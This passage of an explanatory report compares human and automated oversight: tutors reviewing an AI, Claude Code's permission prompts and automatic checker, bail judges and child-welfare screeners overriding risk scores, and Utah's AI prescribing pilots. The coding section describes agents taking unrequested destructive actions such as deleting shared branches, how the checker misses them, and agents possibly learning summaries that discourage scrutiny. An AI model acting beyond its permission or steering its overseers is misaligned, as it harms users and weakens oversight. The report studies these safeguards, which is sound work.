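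After two months the researchers added features that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. They also used the tutors' comments to rewrite the AI's instructions once. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing odd cases gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, because they seldom saw a comment lead to a better answer.

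Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens cannot fix this unless the organisation connects overseers' interventions to the system's later behaviour and to the people affected. Berger's analysis suggests another reason to make these connections, which is that overseers who learn what happened after an intervention could also learn which of the AI's answers to doubt. Faas and colleagues interviewed only eight tutors and did not measure how many faults they found, so whether more satisfying oversight is also more accurate remains untested.

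## Permission prompts in an AI coding tool

A programmer who uses an AI coding tool also oversees it. The programmer gives an AI agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and then has to judge both the code it writes and the actions it takes along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats these two judgments as separate problems because an action's effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent could fix the bug correctly but delete a colleague's files in the process.

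Until August 2026, Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code, normally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic then gave most of these decisions to an automatic checker and published figures suggesting that the checker was safer than the tool's users. The figures are unusually direct evidence of how well people review an agent's actions, but they come from the company that sells the tool.

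### How the prompts worked

By default, Claude Code asked the user to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It showed the command and waited for an answer, much like the checkout repair workflow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that usually only technical users can judge the raw text of a command.

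Users could also allow whole classes of action by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that allowed certain commands, or letting Claude edit any file in the project folder. They could also run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the commands can reach. Anthropic reported that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut the number of prompts by 84%. Finally, users could switch off nearly all the prompts.

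A rule that lets Claude run only the project's tests is a good example of bounded autonomy, but one that allows any command starting with "python" is much broader than it looks, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, and that many of these rules were as broad as the Python one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without an automatic checker, many users would therefore realistically have had almost no checks.

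### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many were clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one command in 200 is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But most respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

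Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes before editing anything. People may be better at judging plans than commands, for several plausible reasons. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so the programmer can compare it with what they wanted. A command to delete a folder might be sensible or a serious mistake, and its text alone may not show which. Plans are also rarer than commands and arrive before the programmer has turned to other work.

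But the two rejection rates measure different things. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a user who declines a plan can tell Claude what to change, so many rejections may be ordinary requests for revision. People who ask for a plan probably also intend to read it.

Reading a plan carefully before approving it does not protect the programmer if the agent's later commands depart from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

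### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

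Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The checker and the testers agreed on the other 247, stopping 137 and allowing 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
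| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using the testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they refused only six. Perhaps the commands the checker missed also looked less dangerous to the testers.

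Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This is better evidence of alert fatigue than the hospital studies provide, because nearly every prompt was harmless throughout the session. Still, Anthropic does not report whether the software chose the moment of the swap at random. Testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so part of the fall may reflect which testers reached the 50th prompt.

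The fall greatly affects whether prompts are worthwhile. Suppose reading a prompt costs 25 cents of a programmer's time and a dangerous command does $2,000 of damage. Under the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost, asking a reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands is worthwhile if more than about one command in 1,400 is dangerous. If the reviewer catches 5%, more than one command in 400 has to be dangerous.

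### Whether programmers would do better on their own work

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. A programmer who knows a project might notice at once that a command names the wrong folder. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the results could be biased in either direction.

The planted commands may also have been easy for the checker to catch, because it compares each action with what the user asked for, and a command unrelated to the task should stand out. In practice, an agent often does something dangerous while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete shared copies on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. An earlier version of the checker missed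 17% of 52 real cases of such overeager behaviour. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%.

A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100% in the experiment, so judging the testers also requires knowing how many harmless commands they refused. Anthropic did not report that number. In a separate test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' copies of Claude, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4%. Even at that low rate, most blocks are false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. If ten in 10,000 actions are dangerous, the checker stops about eight of them and blocks about 40 harmless ones. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way.

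People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these.

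This result isn't directly comparable with 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session took minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some participants may also have liked the unrequested help, since 88% of those who approved each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But the result suggests that the testers performed poorly partly because of the kind of prompts they saw.

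Yan also tested whether people would do better if they set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They received fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. The comparison is weaker because some people in this group joined later without random assignment. Even so, fewer prompts don't guarantee that people will judge the remaining ones well.

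### Real sessions with and without prompts

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model rated each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

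In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, Claude had taken an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often serious harm happened in each mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The reported percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones, which reverses the result. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

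Users also chose their own mode, so those using different modes may have differed in experience or in how risky their work was. A session with manual approval could still include commands that ran without a prompt under one of the user's broad rules. Auto mode suspends such rules, so some of its advantage may come from suspending them rather than from judging commands better than a person reading the prompt.

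### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. It has since extended the default to every plan, although users can still approve actions manually.

In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, apart from certain protected files. A second language model checks most other actions. In the version that Anthropic described in March, this model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it would block. The second step cut the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

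The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to make a bad decision. Human reviewers don't have this protection when advice comes with a fluent explanation.

When the checker blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user to decide. This escalation can catch an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions, but not an action that the checker wrongly allows. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, which the user could have judged better than any model.

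How well escalation works also depends on the person who receives it. In another arm of Yan's experiment, a language model passed all seven out-of-bounds actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code avoids part of this problem by blocking first and asking the user only when the agent is stuck.

Users can add rules that always trigger a prompt before Claude takes certain actions, such as uploading code to a shared project. They can also write "don't push" in the conversation, and the checker will block uploads. However, the checker may lose that instruction when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold. Anthropic also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

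### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Before it changed the default, Anthropic had studied how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. The resulting paper, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude stops or the user interrupts it.

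Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. These interruptions are manual triggers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents mid-task, which fits this account.

The interruption rate does not show that experienced users are safer. They may give Claude harder tasks that need more guidance, and people who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up early. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic did not count those separately. Users are also unlikely to interrupt an agent that runs overnight.

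The February study also found that Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and described these stops as an important kind of oversight. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification unless the user's instructions call for it. This saves time but gives up some of the escalation that Anthropic had valued six months earlier.

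Anthropic concluded from the study that policymakers should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. It argued that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the aim should be that people can monitor the agent and intervene.

### The case for helping people oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same weakness. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents for long periods lose the attention and skills the job requires. They also argue that developers have designed agents around the software's needs, leaving users to follow a large number of actions while trying to finish their own work.

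They also warn of a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that discourage scrutiny.

Their remedies cover both the software and the organisation that uses it:

- Programmers would review a finished unit of work as a batch, instead of approving its steps one by one.
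- At high-stakes moments, the software would ask a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- Managers would plant known errors in the agent's output, and give reviewers a break or more training if they missed them.
- Reviewers would rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks and regularly do the work without AI.

Anthropic's experiment was in effect a planted-error test, and it shows that such tests can reveal failing attention. It's less clear that Mitchell and colleagues' full set of remedies would restore it. They draw on research from several fields but did not test the remedies together on people supervising coding agents. Another of their proposals, having people record their own view before seeing the AI's, made no overall difference to the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers' attention is a form of workplace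 surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues on more than their titles suggest. Neither thinks that asking a person to approve every command makes an agent safe. Mitchell and colleagues accept bounded autonomy and automatic checks as ways to save human attention for decisions that need it. Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes changes and to be able to step in.

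Anthropic mostly leaves programmers to decide which changes deserve their attention, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to protect programmers' ability to judge those changes. The 13.6% result measures how people perform with ordinary prompts, so it does not settle this disagreement. A more useful trial would plant the same dangerous commands in programmers' own projects, with safeguards to stop the commands from running, and randomly assign people to ordinary prompts, batch reviews with breaks, or the automatic checker.

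## Judges and child-welfare screeners who may overrule a risk score

A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial has to predict what that person will do, and can't check the prediction in advance the way a programmer can often check whether a command is dangerous. Many American courts therefore give judges a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Some counties give child-welfare workers a similar score to help them choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Both judges and child-welfare workers may overrule the score.

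Supporters of this discretion argue that judges and screeners know relevant facts that the model lacks. Critics argue that overrides mostly add bias and noise, so that a decision depends on who is on duty or what happened in an earlier case.

### What a bail judge sees

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scores came from a simple points system based on facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. The algorithm recommended detention in the about 16% of cases where the new-arrest score was 6. Otherwise it recommended release, often with regular check-ins.

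The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, including the defendant's race and address and a detailed description of the charges. An officer could add warnings, for example that the defendant had threatened a witness. Judges usually made up their minds from this report before the hearing, in which the defendant appeared by video for less than five minutes.

Judges could override the algorithm without approval for any reason related to the risk of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again). They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention, so the recommendations still influenced judges.

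### Why nobody sees some of the outcomes

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have misbehaved if released, so the court can observe misbehavior only among the defendants who were released. The same problem arose with the alerts that German radiologists rejected, although a later screening could still reveal a missed cancer.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 misbehave. The algorithm would also have released 80, but ten of them are people whom the judge detained. If nine of the other 70 misbehaved, the algorithm's total could be anywhere from nine to 19, compared with the judge's 12, depending on how many of the ten would have misbehaved. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have misbehaved and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged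 from 0% to 98%.

The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's assignment of cases by shift, which gave judges working at similar times similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to what it would be if all defendants were released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants.

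Repeating this for defendants below each risk score showed what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

Without this step, a strict judge could look more skilled than a lenient one simply by jailing more people.

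### How the judges did against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (margin of error roughly 78% to 100%). On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers also estimate, with much less certainty, that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random (margin of error about 42% to 97%).

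The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. If that estimate is right, the defendants the judges jailed were safer than the ones they released. But the estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the jailed defendants may not have been safer.

The main result depends on the extended trend being right. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made cautious assumptions about the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The figure was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which allows for the possibility that judges might have been trying to prevent violent crime rather than missed court dates. But misconduct here includes any new arrest, and arrests depend partly on where the police look.

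The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

### What set the better judges apart

Better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, party, race and gender did not predict skill, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way.

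The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used the other information they had. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people whose reports contained an officer's warning, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

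Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rates hardly changed. This is a clear example of noise, since a defendant's chance of being jailed depended on what a stranger had done.

The better judges may have succeeded partly because of the conditions they set when they released someone. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while weaker judges relied more on money bail, a payment required for release. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, the better judges could get better results than the algorithm without being better at predicting who is dangerous.

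Public pressure does not appear to improve overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The rate at which they followed it returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little.

### Whether supplying a score changes decisions

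Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the scores, so that study cannot show how the judges would have decided without them. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of another pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), by randomly choosing which cases would come with its recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of its kind. In preliminary data, it found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences.

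Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that the recommendations did not make decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. Random assignment allowed the researchers to measure this without seeing how detained people would have behaved. Suppose, with invented numbers and a simple choice between release and detention, that the two groups turn out as follows:

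| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released and misbehaved | 120 | 110 |
| Released and behaved | 680 | 670 |
| Detained | 200 | 220 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would misbehave if released. The group with the score has ten fewer of them among the released, so it must have ten more among the detained. It also has ten fewer well-behaved people among the released, so the judge must have needlessly detained ten more. Showing the judge the score prevented ten mistakes and caused ten others, so accuracy did not change. The same reasoning cannot give an exact result for the algorithm deciding alone, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained in both groups.

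*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges who received PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that the recommendations influenced the judges, who might have made most of the same decisions without them.

*Triage Score* (2026) reports a newer trial in Utah that collected all the information available to the judge, including the written grounds for each arrest. Released people with similar files could then be used to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. This works only if the judge did not act on information that the trial failed to collect.

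### Overrides and race in Kentucky

Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The state later made them mandatory and added recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but the actual rate rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

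In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame for a released person's later crime if the algorithm had advised release.

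But white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In a 2019 paper, Albright found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarises the reform as having widened racial gaps without increasing releases overall. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that differences between judges also contributed. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants would have gained more from the new policy even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike.

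This comparison concerns only judges' decisions, so it does not require knowing how detained people would have behaved if released. For the same reason, it cannot show which overrides were mistaken. Two defendants with the same score may differ in ways only the judge could see, but a consistent difference by race in judges' decisions is good reason to suspect bias.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

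Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score since August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener gathers information, checks the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and sends the report and score to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those alleging serious physical or sexual abuse, so the score can affect the decision only for other reports.

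The first version combined two predictions:

- the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate
- the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did.

The software converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could still decline to investigate if they documented the reason.

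The tool had more effect on which families the county investigated than on how many. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. Among cases that met the mandatory threshold when the researchers recalculated the scores, the rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

### When the tool displayed wrong scores

The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. The software had sometimes returned zeros when it looked up a family's records, so a long history could appear empty. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen for 11,802 reports.

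| Score on the screen | Recalculated score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| 11–15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Mandatory | All cases | 66% |
| Mandatory | Below the mandatory threshold | 57% |

If workers had followed the displayed scores, the investigation rates for scores of 11 to 15 would have been the same. Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a score was too high, they investigated less often only if the displayed score was near the top of the scale.

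The screeners also seem to have chosen their extra investigations well. When a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, more than half of the investigated cases led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others. But selection limits this comparison too, because nobody knows how many of the uninvestigated families needed services.

The workers probably did not detect the fault itself. They could open the original records, and a family with a long history would have looked worrying whatever the score. The fault affected scores for about the first year and a half. Similarly, the doctors using the failing heart-sound AI corrected some of its answers but seldom noticed that it had become less reliable.

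De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the records and experience making these decisions before the tool existed both helped the workers. The tool displayed only a score. Displaying the facts behind it might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded workers to trust the summary and stop checking the records.

### Racial gaps with and without workers' discretion

In Kentucky, judges' overrides widened the gap between Black and white defendants. In Allegheny County, workers' overrides made the gap smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues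 (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations. These are the corrected investigation rates:

| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The disparity was almost the same with the tool as before the tool was introduced. Workers kept the tool from widening the disparity but did little to reduce it.

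Under the hypothetical rule, the county would have investigated more children of both races, so part of the contrast may come from the choice of cutoff. But even if the county had followed a much stricter rule and investigated only the mandatory cases, the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

A smaller gap in investigation rates between groups is not necessarily fairer, because if children in one group face more danger, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. An investigation can also bring a family help or frighten it needlessly.

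In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. The corrected data reversed that order, with the tool right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

Measuring accuracy is even harder here than in bail cases, because an investigation can change the outcome. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or received another report within two months. A child is less likely to be removed if nobody investigates, so if workers rejected a correct warning from the tool, that warning could look like a false alarm.

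### What workers knew that the score did not

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021. The most important fact missing from the score was the allegation. One screener said the score would not reflect a report that a father had killed the mother in front of their children. Another described a family that the county had just investigated and found to be coping well. When an anonymous caller repeated the same complaint, the score was high again.

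In one case, the tool gave the highest possible score, 20, to a family with many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental-health services. The child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. In another, the tool rated a family as low risk, but the screener wanted to investigate because the mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine and someone had reported the same thing before.

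Nine of the 13 also thought the tool scored families too high if they had used many public services. If a richer family paid for private therapy, the therapy would not appear in the county's data. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so correcting for the inflated scores could narrow the racial gap without anyone considering race. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Others did consider race, because they believed people were quicker to report Black families.

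The interviews make this explanation plausible but cannot confirm it, because they took place about three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. Workers can also be wrong about what information a model uses. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Some workers explained high scores by pointing to parents' criminal records, which the model did not use.

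The Douglas County teams looked at the score only after they had discussed the case and reached a view, a form of cognitive forcing that left the score with very little influence. They took the score as confirmation if it agreed with them, and usually found reasons why it was wrong if it didn't. They dismissed mid-range scores as useless, and a high score changed only two decisions, both in favour of investigating.

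### Later evaluations

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) and the department's current web page both describe the tool as still in use. The score now estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. In the second version, introduced in November 2018, the county stopped using data on welfare payments and added birth records. It also created a low-risk category in which cases are not investigated unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

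The official evaluation of the tool's first version, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found mixed results. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, accuracy improved for children the county investigated but may have fallen slightly for those it did not. The tool reduced racial differences in investigation rates and did not lower the number of investigations.

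In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, Grimon and Mills found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

The advantages that De-Arteaga and colleagues observed may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. This may be because new workers have fewer bad habits to unlearn. But if nobody learns to judge a case without the score, as Bainbridge would have feared, fewer people will be able to tell when the score is wrong.

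### When private information helps

The bail study shows that private information justifies an override only if it helps predict the outcome and the person gives it roughly the right weight. Almost every judge had facts that the algorithm lacked, but only about one in ten used them well enough to beat it.

Overrides worked better in Allegheny County when the score was wrong about something workers could look up, or left out something decisive such as the allegation. Faulty data also makes overriding easier to justify because, by the joint-accuracy formula, people then have more errors to fix and fewer correct answers to overturn. The bail algorithm was working as intended, and judges who disagreed with it were usually relying on their own forecast of a defendant's behaviour over the statistical one.

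The noise-and-bias argument is strongest where one person decides quickly from striking facts that predict little. The bail judges worked alone and usually decided before the hearing, whereas screeners in Allegheny County checked records, discussed cases with colleagues and passed them to a supervisor. These differences may explain the results, but no study has varied them while keeping everything else the same. Shared decisions are not always good ones either, since the teams in Douglas County mostly used discussion to explain away scores they disagreed with.

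The studies also applied different tests. Nobody has compared the decisions of Allegheny's workers with those of a correctly working score at the same investigation rate, as Angelova and colleagues did for judges, and the workers might do badly on that test too. It also hasn't been shown whether bail judges would catch scores produced by faulty data.

The two jobs also have different aims. The bail judges were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, so an algorithm that predicts misconduct better is better at the task. Child-welfare workers also have to consider whether a child is in immediate danger and whether an investigation would help. An override can be right even if the tool's prediction was accurate, as with the child who was already in custody.

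Restricting overrides to the best judges would be difficult. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges more reliably than they could identify them, because the results for each judge were too imprecise. They suggest adding to the algorithm the facts that most help the better judges, and giving all judges regular feedback on the people they release. This feedback would show judges when they had wrongly released someone, but not when they had detained someone harmless.

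## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In Utah, two companies are testing AI systems that prescribe medicines, under agreements that stop requiring a doctor's approval after a set number of patients. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Nolla Health's system, launched in October 2026, issues new prescriptions for acne.

### How the state relaxes its rules

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can offer a company a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce particular rules against one product for a limited time, set at 12 months for the prescribing trials. In return, the company follows an agreed safety plan and reports its results. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates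 the industry must take part in any agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

Utah cannot waive federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Under Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, either the Office or the company can end Doctronic's pilot at any time and for any reason. Doctronic then loses its protection from enforcement. The agreement does not give the state's Medical Licensing Board this power. Patients keep their right to sue. Nolla's agreement, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*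 (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

### What Doctronic's AI may renew

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a database for any more recent prescriptions. The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply.

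The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that it also may not renew injectable drugs or medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The AI turns away anyone whose identity or prescription it cannot verify. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

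Serious mistakes are still possible within these bounds. The permitted drugs include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Renewing one of these drugs could be dangerous if the patient's kidneys or heart had worsened since the last renewal. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes similar concerns about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly.

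The AI must escalate a case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information, signs of a complication or complexity above preset thresholds, which the agreement does not give. There are also two manual triggers. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI, can send it to a Doctronic doctor. But the agreement does not require Doctronic to show pharmacists the patient's answers, so they may have little to check.

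### Where the AI stops being an adviser

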